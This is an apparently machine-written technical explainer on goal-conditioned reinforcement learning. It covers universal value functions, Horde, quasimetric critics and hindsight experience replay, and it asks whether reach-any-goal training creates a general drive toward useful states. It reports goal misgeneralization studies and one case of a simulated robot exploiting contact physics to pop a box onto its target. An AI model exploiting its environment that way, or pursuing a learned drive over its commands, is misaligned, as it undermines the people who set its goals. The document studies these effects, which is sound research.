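# Universal Value Functions and Hindsight Relabeling: Does Training to Reach Any State Create a General Drive?

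## Goals, values and what a drive without a purpose would be

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number its designers assign to what happens. In most textbook problems, the reward represents one fixed purpose, such as winning a game. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning instead trains one program to reach many different goals, giving it a goal along with its view of the situation. Much of this work relies on universal value functions, which estimate future success for any situation and goal, and on hindsight relabeling, which trains them by treating situations the program happened to reach as if they had been its goals.

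This kind of training rewards a program for reaching almost any state. As a result, the program might develop a general preference for positions from which it can reach many other states, whatever goal it is given, though it also might not. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some terms, most of which a small example can introduce.

### States, actions and values

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. A state describes the environment at one moment, an action is a choice available to the agent in that state, and a policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks the action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates these terms with a corridor of five cells, here called, in order, left exit, A, B, C and right exit. The agent can step left or right. An episode is one run from start to finish, and it ends when the agent enters either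 exit. Entering the right exit earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

An agent should care about later rewards as well as the next one, so the usual objective is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, which makes a distant reward worth less because the agent may never reach it. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, a step right is worth 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. With γ = 0, only the step from C has any value. With γ = 1, the agent in B has no reason to prefer right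 to left, since it can turn around later and collect the same reward.

The best values satisfy a recursive condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows, averaged over the states that might follow. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, turns the condition into an update. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the stored estimate toward what the condition demands:

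Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where η is the step size. Murphy works through this by hand with η = 1 and every entry starting at 0. In the first episode the agent dithers between A and B, gets to C and steps out to the right. Only that last step changes anything, setting Q(C, right) to 1. In the second episode the agent walks straight through, and the update at B now includes the 1 stored for C, so Q(B, right) becomes 0.9. In the third, Q(A, right) becomes 0.81. Detours acquire values too: a step left from B merely delays the exit, and its entry settles at about 0.73.

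The maximum in the update uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if the agent took a different one. Q-learning can therefore learn about the best policy from transitions recorded by an older policy, a random policy or a different system, which is called off-policy learning. In practice, the agent stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. This lets it use each transition several times and reduces the correlation between successive training samples.

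Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and uses suitably shrinking step sizes. The proof no longer applies if the table is replaced by a function that has fewer free parameters or must generalize, such as a neural network. Murphy reproduces a well-known counterexample with seven states, in which every reward is 0 and the function could represent the correct values exactly, but off-policy updates drive its parameters to infinity. Learned values are estimates, and goal-conditioned methods often run the same risk because they also combine function approximation with off-policy updates.

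### From a goal to a reward for arriving

The corridor task as described has its purpose built in. In a goal-conditioned version, the agent receives a goal g along with the state and is rewarded for reaching g. The policy and the values now depend on both the state and the goal, so the values become V(s, g) and Q(s, a, g). The goal the agent receives is called the commanded goal, and the goal that a visited state satisfies, whether or not the agent was aiming for it, is called the achieved goal.

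*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description that the agent can take as input, paired with a function that measures whether, or how nearly, a state achieves it. A goal therefore need not be a single state. The description might be the target coordinates of a block, with a tolerance around them, or a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", with a yes-or-no classifier as the test. Only the reward changes from goal to goal. Where actions lead stays the same, so anything the agent learns about the layout while pursuing one goal is relevant to all the others.

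When the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, V(s, g) is roughly a discounted success rate from s to g, as *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets it. It therefore measures reachability, meaning how reliably and quickly the agent can get from s to g. In the corridor, C has the highest value of the three inner cells when the goal is the right exit, and the ranking reverses when the goal is the left exit, even though the corridor itself hasn't changed.

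Some work, such as *DISCOVER* (2025), a method for choosing practice goals, instead gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step on which it has not yet achieved the goal. The value of going from A to the right exit is then −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or −2.71. Both conventions give the same ranking, provided that the episode ends when the agent arrives and otherwise continues without limit. An agent that arrives after d steps receives γ^(d−1) under the earlier convention and −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ) under this one, and each is a fixed linear function of the other.

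Under both conventions the reward is sparse. Almost every step earns the same reward, so the agent can't tell which steps were good until it happens to reach the goal. This hardly matters in the corridor, where an agent that starts at A and flips a coin at each cell leaves by the right exit one time in four. But if a task needs twenty correct choices in a row, with two options each time, an agent choosing at random gets them all right about once in a million tries, and every stored value stays at zero until then. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), which uses human feedback to guide exploration, describes such training as largely devoid of learning signals. Learning is still slow after the first success. The worked example needed three episodes to carry a value back over three cells, and *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025)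 identifies this slow spread of values from goal states back to starting states as a main source of inefficiency.

The obvious remedy is a denser reward, such as one that rises as the agent gets closer to its goal, but this can backfire. If a wall stands between the agent and its goal, an agent rewarded for closeness can get stuck at the wall, where the distance may be shortest. Murphy's example is a soccer player with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is some score for states, avoids this because the bonuses cancel along the way and don't change the ranking of policies. But someone still has to think of a useful Φ. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) treats sparse goal rewards as a current problem and lists reward shaping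 of this general kind, relabeling and universal value functions among the standard responses. Relabeling keeps the sparse reward but changes which goal the agent's experience counts toward.

### What "the agent values reaching states" can mean

People describe agents trained this way as valuing the states they can reach. This description conflates three claims. In all three, "prefers" means only that the agent chooses in a regular pattern, and does not imply that the agent feels anything.

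One is competence, meaning that the agent can reach any cell it is told to reach. This leaves open what the agent tends to do without a command, just as a map of the corridor shows the way to every cell without marking any as the destination. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a study of trained systems that stay capable while pursuing the wrong thing, draws a related distinction. It counts as a model's goals only those capabilities that the model exhibits without further tuning.

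Another is a preference that lasts only as long as the command. An agent told to take the right exit ranks C above A and acts on that ranking, but it reverses the ranking when told to take the left exit. It may often pass through B because B lies between other places, but it doesn't value B for its own sake. If the commanded goal is an exit, the agent takes it and can never reach any other cell again.

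The strongest claim is that the agent prefers widely useful states whatever the command. B is the natural candidate in the corridor, since every cell lies within two steps of it, and the exits are the worst, since nothing lies beyond them. An agent of this sort acts as though it were maximizing something like

V(s, g) + λU(s)

where U scores how useful a state is in general and does not depend on g, and λ is a positive weight. (POWER and empowerment are two proposals for measuring something like U.) Only this deserves the name of an unconditional drive: a preference for some states that persists whatever goal the agent receives, and when it receives none. A large λ would make the agent disobedient. A small one might show up only when the command leaves a choice open.

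Such a drive is fairly easy to build on purpose. Colas and colleagues review methods that reward agents for novelty, surprise or learning progress, and an agent with a permanent bonus of this kind keeps that preference whatever command it is given. They distinguish these agents from autotelic agents, which invent their own goals and practice them. An autotelic agent still acts on one goal at a time, so setting its own goals doesn't by itself give it an unconditional drive. The interesting case is an agent that develops U without anyone having written it into the reward.

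### What behavior would tell them apart

Researchers can easily test competence by giving the agent each goal in turn and counting how often it gets there. They can test whether the agent's preference follows the command by changing the goal mid-episode and watching whether the agent turns around.

An unconditional drive is harder to detect, because an agent that only follows commands also spends time in useful places. Frequent visits to B aren't evidence of such a drive when B is on the way to the commanded goal. The evidence has to come from situations where following the command and seeking generally useful states require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise for a true goal and a proxy, a different goal that calls for much the same behavior. A situation distinguishes the two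 if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. In the paper's example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce the same behavior until someone moves the cheese.

In the corridor, commanding an exit can distinguish an agent with an unconditional drive from one without. Suppose the agent is in C and is commanded to take the right exit. An agent with no such drive leaves at once, for a return of 1, while one with a strong enough drive lingers in C or returns to B. Lingering is good evidence of a drive only when it lowers the return substantially, which depends on the discount factor. A trip to B and back before leaving cuts the return to 0.81 when γ = 0.9, but only to about 0.98 when γ = 0.99, and doesn't reduce it at all when γ = 1. When the command leaves the agent indifferent,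 as with two equally short routes to the same goal, a consistent choice of the better-connected route would point to a weak drive, as long as that route isn't also the safer one.

Other explanations can produce the same behavior. An agent that has learned that commands often change halfway through may wait near the middle so that it can reach the next goal quickly. Incompetence can also look like a fondness for the middle. An agent that starts in B and chooses each move by coin flip will be in B twice on average before it falls out of an exit, counting the start, and in A and C only once each. A preference that appears only when the command is withheld is weak evidence, because a network that has always had a goal as input may do almost anything with a blank one. The evidence is much stronger if the preference appears under many different commands, in an agent that has been shown to be able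 to reach the goals it is neglecting.

In at least one clear case, training turned a means into something like an end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent in a maze of keys and chests. Each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck. In testing the researchers reversed the ratio. The agent behaved as though its aim were to collect as many keys as possible, with occasional visits to chests. The paper suggests that keys may have been easier to learn about because they gave a less sparse signal than chests and were correlated with reward in training. The agent had one fixed reward and no commanded goals, so this result can't settle what goal-conditioned training does, but it shows that a learned preference for something useful can persist after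 that thing stops being useful.

Good performance in training wouldn't rule this out either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal make up a small enough share of training, some policy fully optimizes the proxy and still scores within a given tolerance of the best. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, failing completely in 1% of situations lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The theorem doesn't show that a learning algorithm would find such a policy, but in their grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes did produce agents that followed the proxy.

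Hindsight relabeling treats a state the agent visited as if it had been the goal and rewards the agent for reaching it. The method is meant to make the agent competent at reaching goals and to make it prefer whichever goal it is given. Whether it also produces a drive toward reachable, controllable states, regardless of the goal given, is an open question.

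## One value function for every goal

An agent that has to reach many goals could learn a separate value function for each of them. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, proposed a more economical method for agents whose goal keeps changing. DG-learning (DG for "distance to goal") does without a reward and stores distances instead. A companion paper from the same year, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, defines DG(s, a, g) as the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. After a step from s to s′, the agent updates

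DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − η) DG(s, a, g) + η [ 1 + minₐ′ DG(s′, a′, g) ]

and counts the distance from g to itself as zero. This is Q-learning with a cost of 1 per step in place of the reward and a minimum in place of the maximum.

The update works for any g, whichever goal the agent was pursuing when it took the step. An agent that steps from B to C on its way to the right exit can also record that C is one step from B, and can revise its estimate of the distance from B through C to every other cell. Kaelbling calls this all-goals updating. When the goals kept changing, her agents needed an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning. The method doesn't speed up learning for the current goal, because the ordinary update already covers it.

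This kind of table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, so it can get very large. The corridor needs only 50 entries, but a grid of 100 by 100 cells with four moves needs 400 million. To reduce the number of entries, Kaelbling stored distances only to states in the same neighborhood and to a few nearby landmarks, and planned longer trips from landmark to landmark. On a small grid with unreliable moves, this version learned faster at first but ended up with somewhat worse routes.

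### Many learners on one stream of experience

A table is of little use to a robot whose sensor readings rarely repeat exactly. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) replaced the table with many small learners, called demons, that all train on the same experience. Each demon estimates the answer to one question about the future, such as how soon the robot will hit a wall if it keeps driving. The paper calls this answer a general value function.

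Four things define the question: a policy to follow, a reward to add up, a terminal reward, and a function γ(s) that determines when the sum ends. On arrival in s, the sum ends with probability 1 − γ(s), but the robot carries on. In the paper's example, a question about a race can end at the halfway point even though the race does not. One stream of experience can serve many goals because each demon's sum ends at a different event, and nobody has to reset the robot.

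The researchers tried this on a wheeled robot that spun in place at random for 100,000 time steps of about a tenth of a second each. Meanwhile, eight demons learned policies for maximizing eight different sensor readings. When the researchers gave each demon control in turn, all eight performed close to optimally. A single demon that learned while controlling the robot needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight policies took only four times as long as learning one. The eight demons learned off-policy with function approximation, a combination that can make estimates grow without bound, so Sutton and colleagues used algorithms designed to remain stable in that setting.

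Horde's demons share experience, but each has its own parameters. If no demon is trained to reach a particular spot, the system has no value estimate for reaching it, even when another demon has learned to reach a spot ten centimeters away.

### What V(s, g) measures

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection with one function, V(s, g; θ), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of a neural network. They argued that goals have as much structure as states. Two neighboring cells have similar values for a distant goal, and a distant cell has similar values whichever of the two neighbors is the goal. "Universal" means the function covers every goal in some chosen set, not every conceivable goal.

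Each goal has its own pseudo-reward and pseudo-discount, so called because the environment doesn't have to pay the reward or stop when the agent arrives. When goals are single states, they are in essence

R_g(s, a, s′) = 1 if s′ = g, and 0 otherwise

γ_g(s′) = 0 if s′ = g, and γ otherwise.

The second line matters as much as the first. Without it, an agent could earn the reward repeatedly by stepping off the goal and back on, and V would measure how often the agent can visit g. With it, an attempt pays at most once. An agent that first arrives on its T-th step earns γ^(T−1), and one that never arrives earns nothing, so the best achievable value is

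V*(s, g) = max E[ γ^(T−1) ]

where the maximum is over policies and an attempt that never arrives counts as zero.

Suppose the interaction has probability 1 − γ of ending after each step. Then γ^(T−1) is the probability that it lasts long enough for the agent to reach g on step T, and V*(s, g) is the probability that an agent acting optimally to reach g gets there before the interaction ends. Schaul and colleagues accordingly describe the learned function as approximating the discounted probability of reaching g from s.

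V doesn't distinguish delay from risk, so it isn't purely a measure of distance. The 0.81 from A to the right exit reflects delay alone, but a one-step gamble that succeeds 81% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent stranded forever would have the same value.

### Two embeddings and a table

The most direct approach is to join the state and the goal into one input and train an ordinary network to output the value. The design favored in the 2015 paper has two streams. One network turns the state into a short list of numbers called an embedding, φ(s), and another turns the goal into an embedding of the same length, ψ(g). A simple function h then combines the two embeddings into a value, usually by taking the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

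The corridor shows how this can work. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are:

| Current cell | Goal: left exit | Goal: A | Goal: B | Goal: C | Goal: right exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

State A has a value of 0.9 when A is the goal because the reward comes on entry, so the agent has to step out and return. The values in the two exit columns can be written as dot products of a vector φ for each state and a vector ψ for each goal. If ψ is (1, −1) for the left exit and (1, 1) for the right exit, and φ is (0.905, −0.095) for A, (0.9, 0) for B and (0.905, 0.095) for C, the dot products reproduce all six values exactly. For A and the right exit, for example, 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81. Two numbers per state save nothing when there are only two goals, but the saving is large if a handful of numbers per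 state is enough for hundreds of goals.

The length of these lists limits how complicated the table can be, a limit mathematicians call its rank. Schaul and colleagues built their training method around it:

1. Write the known values in a table with one row per state and one column per goal. Many cells may be empty.
2. Factorize the table. That is, find a short list of numbers for each row and each column whose dot products match the known cells as closely as possible. This step ignores what the states and goals look like.
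3. Train φ to output a state's list when given the state, and train ψ to output a goal's list when given the goal. This is ordinary regression, and the two networks can train separately.
4. Optionally, join the networks and fine-tune them together on the values.

The third step lets the method handle a new goal. A factorized table has no embedding for a goal missing from its columns, but ψ can produce one for any goal it can take as input. Training in stages was also about ten times as fast as training the joined network directly on a small grid world. Schaul and colleagues put the speedup at 10 to 100 times in slides for a talk on the paper.

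All this assumes that the values in the table are already known. When they weren't, the researchers first trained a Horde, with one demon per training goal, and filled the table with the demons' estimates. They tested this with 12 demons in a three-room grid world. The network's predictions were no worse on 25 goals without demons than on the 12 with them, though the network showed signs of overfitting as training went on.

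The other option was to dispense with both the Horde and the table. The agent picks a stored transition and a goal at random and applies Q-learning to the network directly:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a, g) + η [ r_g + γ_g maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g) ]

This is Kaelbling's all-goals updating with a random sample of goals and a network in place of the table. It also bootstraps, meaning the network's own estimates supply part of its training targets. Because all goals share the same parameters, an error about one goal can spread to others and come back through their targets. Schaul and colleagues found that training was prone to instability. Much smaller learning rates sometimes helped but slowed learning. For their experiment they changed h to γ^‖φ − ψ‖, which is γ raised to the distance between the two embeddings. This keeps the estimates between 0 and 1, where all the correct values lie, so they can't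 diverge.

### What the 2015 experiments found

The tests were small and are now mostly of historical interest. Most used two grid worlds. One has four rooms joined by doorways. The other, Lava World, has cells that kill the agent and doors that teleport it to the next room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The main score, policy quality, measures how well an agent does when it acts on the learned values. A score of 0 matches random movement, and 100% matches the best possible behavior.

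In the first test, the researchers gave the method correct values and tested how short the lists could be. Fairly short lists were enough for optimal behavior, though longer lists kept reducing the errors in the values. An agent only needs the right action to have the highest value, so it can act perfectly on values that are somewhat wrong. With seven numbers per state, the method could also fill in missing cells, and performance declined gradually as the researchers hid more of the table.

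They also factorized the values for the four-room grid into three numbers per state and colored a map of the grid by each number to see what it encoded. The first number appeared to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners. The other two together appeared to identify the room.

The pattern in that first number comes from the layout of the rooms and the definition of the reward. The researchers supplied the correct values, so no agent had to develop the pattern. The individual numbers also depend on how one factorizes the values. In the corridor, the embeddings (1, 0.81), (0.9, 0.9) and (0.81, 1) for A, B and C, with (1, 0) for the left exit and (0, 1) for the right, give the same six values as before, but both numbers have different meanings than in the earlier version. An agent that follows the values acts on the whole dot product, in which the other numbers can outweigh the first.

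Filling in missing entries in a table of values is easier than estimating values for a goal that has no column in the table. In a one-room Lava World, the researchers trained the network on a random half of the possible goals and tested it on the other half. Its values for the unseen goals were good enough to be useful, but this was interpolation, since every unseen goal was surrounded by training goals.

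In a harder test, the agent trained only on goals in three of the four rooms and was then tested on goals in the fourth. Policy quality there was 24% ± 8%, about a quarter of the way from random movement to optimal behavior. The agent had already encountered the fourth room's cells as states, but never as goals. The two networks shared their first layers so that what φ learned about these cells as states could help ψ represent them as goals. The result shows some transfer from learning about states to reaching them as goals, but the agent was still far from competent in the fourth room.

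Arora (2024), in *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, repeated the test with an agent that chooses among multi-step skills as well as single actions. After training on 25 goals in three rooms, the agent reached goals in the fourth room in about the optimal number of steps. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to three unseen goals with ten episodes each.

The largest of the 2015 tests used the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. Each of 150 pellets on the screen was a goal, which the network received as a pair of coordinates, and each had a demon that learned its values from screen images. The researchers built the universal function from 29 of these demons, then compared its value maps for five other pellets with the maps those pellets' own demons had learned. The maps look alike, and the researchers concluded that a small Horde can stand in for a much larger one.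 But this evidence is only visual, and for actual play they report only that the resulting policies were decent in preliminary trials.

Schaul and colleagues tested direct bootstrapping in a two-room Lava World of 10 by 10 cells. After 10,000 updates, the network generalized well as long as it had trained on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs, but it never reached full policy quality. In their slides, they mention "some stability issues" with bootstrapping and say supervised training works better. They also showed in the paper that the learned values gave an agent a head start on new goals, and proposed using them as ready-made skills.

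### Building in the triangle inequality

The dot product is convenient, but it knows nothing about travel. Nothing prevents a two-stream network from estimating that A is two steps from C, that C is one step from the right exit, and that A is ten steps from the right exit. These estimates can't all be right, because the agent could go by way of C. In a metric, the mathematical term for a well-behaved distance, the triangle inequality rules this out:

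d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that optimal goal-reaching values obey the triangle inequality when the agent receives −1 for every step it spends away from its goal. Under this reward, −Q works like a distance. The intuition behind the proof is that one way to reach z is to go to y first, and the best policy for reaching z does at least as well as that.

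Something similar holds for the 0-or-1 reward of the 2015 paper. An agent can always try for w first and then for g, so

V*(s, g) ≥ γ V*(s, w) V*(w, g)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of lengths. Going from A to the right exit by way of B gives 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is exactly the value of the direct route, since B is on the way.

Once a network that satisfies the triangle inequality by construction has learned the legs of a journey, its estimate for the whole journey can't exceed the sum of its estimates for the legs, even if that pair of endpoints never came up in training.

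Ordinary distances are the same in both directions, though, and many journeys are not. The agent can step from C into the right exit but can't step back. Liu and colleagues therefore added two parts together:

d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + maxᵢ max( hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y), 0 )

Here f is a network that embeds each point, and each hᵢ is a learned score. The first part is a symmetric distance. The second adds length when some score is higher at x than at y, so it can differ between the two directions. A quasimetric is a metric that need not be symmetric, and the paper's theorems concern a slight generalization of it. The authors prove that their formula, with enough scores, can approximate any continuous function of this generalized type on a bounded, closed space. Their proof sets the symmetric part to zero, so the second part is sufficient in principle. The argument for keeping the first part is that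 it speeds up learning.

The researchers tested the new design on 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand. They compared it with a single network with a joined input, a two-stream network whose goal embedding also depends on the state, and three earlier designs that respect the triangle inequality. All the architectures had about the same number of parameters and used the same learning algorithm, which included hindsight relabeling. Over five runs each, the new design matched or beat the others on every task, and none of the other designs was consistently the next best. The symmetric part alone learned faster than the asymmetric part alone, but neither matched the combination. In the tested version, the goal's embedding also depends on the current state, so the triangle inequality holds exactly between embeddings but only approximately between places in the world.

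*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) proves that the best goal-reaching values, with their sign reversed, always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric arises this way in some environment. The values for one fixed goal can be any function of the state, so this structure appears only when one function has to serve many goals.

That theorem is about the best possible values. The paper notes that the values of an agent's current policy need not form a quasimetric. Suppose an agent can walk from A to C and from C to the exit on command, but takes longer than those two trips combined when told to go from A to the exit. Its travel times violate the triangle inequality. A network that enforces the inequality would give the value the agent could achieve by chaining the two trips, which is higher than the value of its current policy. *Quasimetric Value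 Functions with Dense Rewards* (2024) finds conditions under which a current policy's values do obey the inequality. It also shows that the best possible values still obey it when the agent receives a shaping bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes how the 2023 method trains the distance. With a reward of −1 per step, the method makes d(s, g) as large as possible on average for random pairs of states and goals, while penalizing any observed step from s to s′ whose length d(s, s′) exceeds 1. In the corridor, the training pushes A and the right exit apart. Three observed steps join them, each of length at most 1, so the triangle inequality stops the distance at 3, the correct value. The method uses no bootstrapped targets, and estimates don't have to travel back from the goal one step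 at a time. Its weakness is that the limit of 1 applies to every recorded step, including any the agent made by luck and couldn't count on repeating.

The 2025 paper concerns offline learning, in which the agent has only a fixed set of recorded experience. It takes the distance from Interval Quasimetric Embeddings, a newer type of network whose output is always a quasimetric. The two-stream design is also still used, for instance in contrastive critics, which learn to tell likely future states from unlikely ones. The 2026 paper on selective reward stimulation still lists universal value functions as standard, so one function that takes the goal as an input has outlasted the training method that Schaul and colleagues preferred in 2015, which used a Horde, a table and a factorization.

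## Learning from failure by changing the goal afterward

A universal value function can learn about any goal from any transition, but the agent still has to pick which goals to train on. Picking them at random wastes most of the effort when rewards are sparse, because the stored transitions almost never reach the chosen goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained the agent on goals it had reached while aiming for something else. They give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little except that the shot failed, while a person can also see that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

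Their method, usually shortened to HER, became the standard form of hindsight relabeling.

### The algorithm

Hindsight experience replay (HER) needs two functions. The success test, f_g(s), returns 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 if it doesn't. The goal mapping, m(s), returns a goal that s satisfies. If goals are complete states, then m(s) = s. If a state is a pair of coordinates (x, y) and a goal specifies only x, then m((x, y)) = x. For a robot that moves a box, the state includes joint angles and velocities, but m(s) might return only the box's position.

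Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state. Run an episode in which the agent follows its current policy for g, with some random exploration mixed in.
2. Store each transition (s, a, r, s′) together with g. The reward r is 0 if s′ satisfies g and −1 otherwise.
3. Choose a state that the agent visited in the episode and apply m to it, which gives an achieved goal g′. The simplest choice is the last state.
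4. Store the transition again with g′ in place of g, and recompute the reward for g′.
5. Draw random samples from the buffer and update the values for whichever goal each sample carries, using an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning.

*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes a variant that stores each transition only once and swaps its goal with some probability when drawing it for training.

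The swap is legitimate because the goal affects which action the agent chooses but not how the environment responds. Given state s and action a, the next state would have been the same (or equally likely) under any other goal. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use a transition the agent collected while pursuing g to learn about g′ as well as g.

This reasoning fails if the command changes the environment. Suppose the corridor had a door between B and C that opened only for an agent commanded to take the right exit. An agent with that command walks from B to C, and relabeling makes C the goal. The agent then learns that a step right from B reaches C when its command is C, which is false because the door stays closed under that command. HER also needs a reward that the program can recompute for any goal. When outcomes are random, relabeling can make a state the agent reached by luck look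 like one it can reach at will.

### A bit-flipping episode by hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, and action i flips bit i. Each episode has a random starting row and a random target row, and the agent receives −1 per step until the two match. Take three bits, with 000 as the start and 111 as the commanded goal, and suppose a beginner flips the first bit, then the third, then the first again:

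| Flip | New state | Reward if the goal is 111 | Reward if the goal is 001 | Reward if the goal is 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 100 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Third bit | 101 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| First bit | 001 | −1 | 0 | not used |

Under the commanded goal, the agent receives the same penalty for all three flips. If the goal is changed to the final state, 001, the last flip succeeds, and the agent learns that flipping the first bit turns 101 into 001. The intermediate state 101 can also serve as a goal for the two flips that led to it.

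The episode is a poor example of how to reach 001, though, because the agent flipped the first bit and then flipped it back, when flipping the third bit alone would have been enough. With γ = 0.9, the correct values of its three actions for the goal 001 are −1.9, −1 and 0, while flipping the third bit at the start is worth 0. Q-learning compares actions by their values, so it can learn to prefer the direct flip once the buffer contains it, whereas a program that only imitated relabeled episodes would copy the detour.

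In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) found experimentally that Q-learning outperformed behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions, when both used relabeled data. Rewards of −1 and 0 also worked significantly better than rewards of 0 and 1, even though the two conventions can rank policies identically.

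In the 2017 experiment, a neural network trained by Q-learning solved the problem only up to 13 bits without relabeling, but up to 50 with it. Thirteen bits have 8,192 possible states and 50 have about 10¹⁵, so the agent can't have visited more than a tiny fraction of the states in the larger problem. It must have generalized to goals it had never seen. That is fairly easy in bit-flipping, since the best policy is to flip any bit that differs from the target, regardless of the other bits. The researchers acknowledge that a reward for getting closer to the target would also have solved this toy problem, but HER works without anyone having to design such a reward.

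### The 2017 robot experiments

The larger tests used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the gripper's fingers were locked, and the arm had to move a box to a target on a table. In the sliding task, the arm had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, the target was in the air, so the arm had to grasp the box and lift it. Goals were object positions, and m(s) returned the object's current position. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

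The experiments used DDPG, an algorithm related to Q-learning that handles continuous movements. One network outputs an action and a second estimates its Q-value. Over five runs with different random seeds, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With the best version of HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

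To help the agents learn pick-and-place, the researchers recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training episodes there. They later found this was unnecessary as long as some of the targets were on the table. In the pushing task, an agent learned to press the box into the table so that the simulator's contact forces popped it out onto the target. The researchers added a penalty to stop this.

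They also compared four ways of choosing the achieved goals:

- *Final* uses the last state of the episode.
- *Future* uses k random states that came later in the same episode than the transition.
- *Episode* uses k random states from anywhere in the same episode.
- *Random* uses k random states from all of training so far.

Every strategy except random solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. The future strategy did best overall, with k at 4 or 8, and was the only one that came close to solving the sliding task. The random strategy may have done worse because a state from another episode is usually not one that the transition led to, so most rewards remain −1. Values of k above 8 made the results worse. With k = 4, a fifth of the stored samples still carry the commanded goal, but that share shrinks as k grows, and the agent gets less practice on the goals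 it will receive.

When the researchers replaced the binary reward with a shaped one based on the object's distance from the target, DDPG failed on every task, with or without HER. They suggest this happened because the shaped reward measures something different from success and because it penalizes clumsy early attempts, so some agents learned not to touch the box at all. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for shaping bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because those are added to the original reward, while the distance-based reward replaced it.

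Finally, the researchers ran a pick-and-place policy trained entirely in simulation on a physical robot, with a separate network estimating the box's position from camera images. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. In simulation the policy had always received the exact position, so it handled small errors in the estimate poorly. After they retrained it with random noise of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Five trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that the skill could transfer.

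### Many goals in training, one that matters

In another experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the agent the same goal in every episode. HER still did much better than DDPG alone. More surprisingly, HER learned faster when the commanded goals varied, and the researchers recommend training on many goals even if only one matters. The comparison is loose because the learning curves come from two separate experiments, but the explanation is plausible. A push that sends the box 10 cm past the target still shows how the gripper moves the box, and that knowledge is useful for every target. Varied commands also lead the agent to try a wider range of pushes.

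The researchers measured competence, meaning how often the agent reached the goal it was given. The agent never had to choose between reaching that goal and keeping its options open, so it could have produced the same success rates with or without a general preference for controllable positions.

Each relabeled sample includes its new goal, so a reward for reaching g′ counts toward Q(s, a, g′) and not toward Q(s, a, g). Training on other goals therefore doesn't change the correct values for the commanded goal. In the single-goal experiment, the agent learned values for many box positions it was never commanded to reach, but it acted only on its values for the commanded one. Because the network shares its parameters across goals, relabeling could still affect the agent's preferences through imperfect generalization. The 2017 experiments didn't test this.

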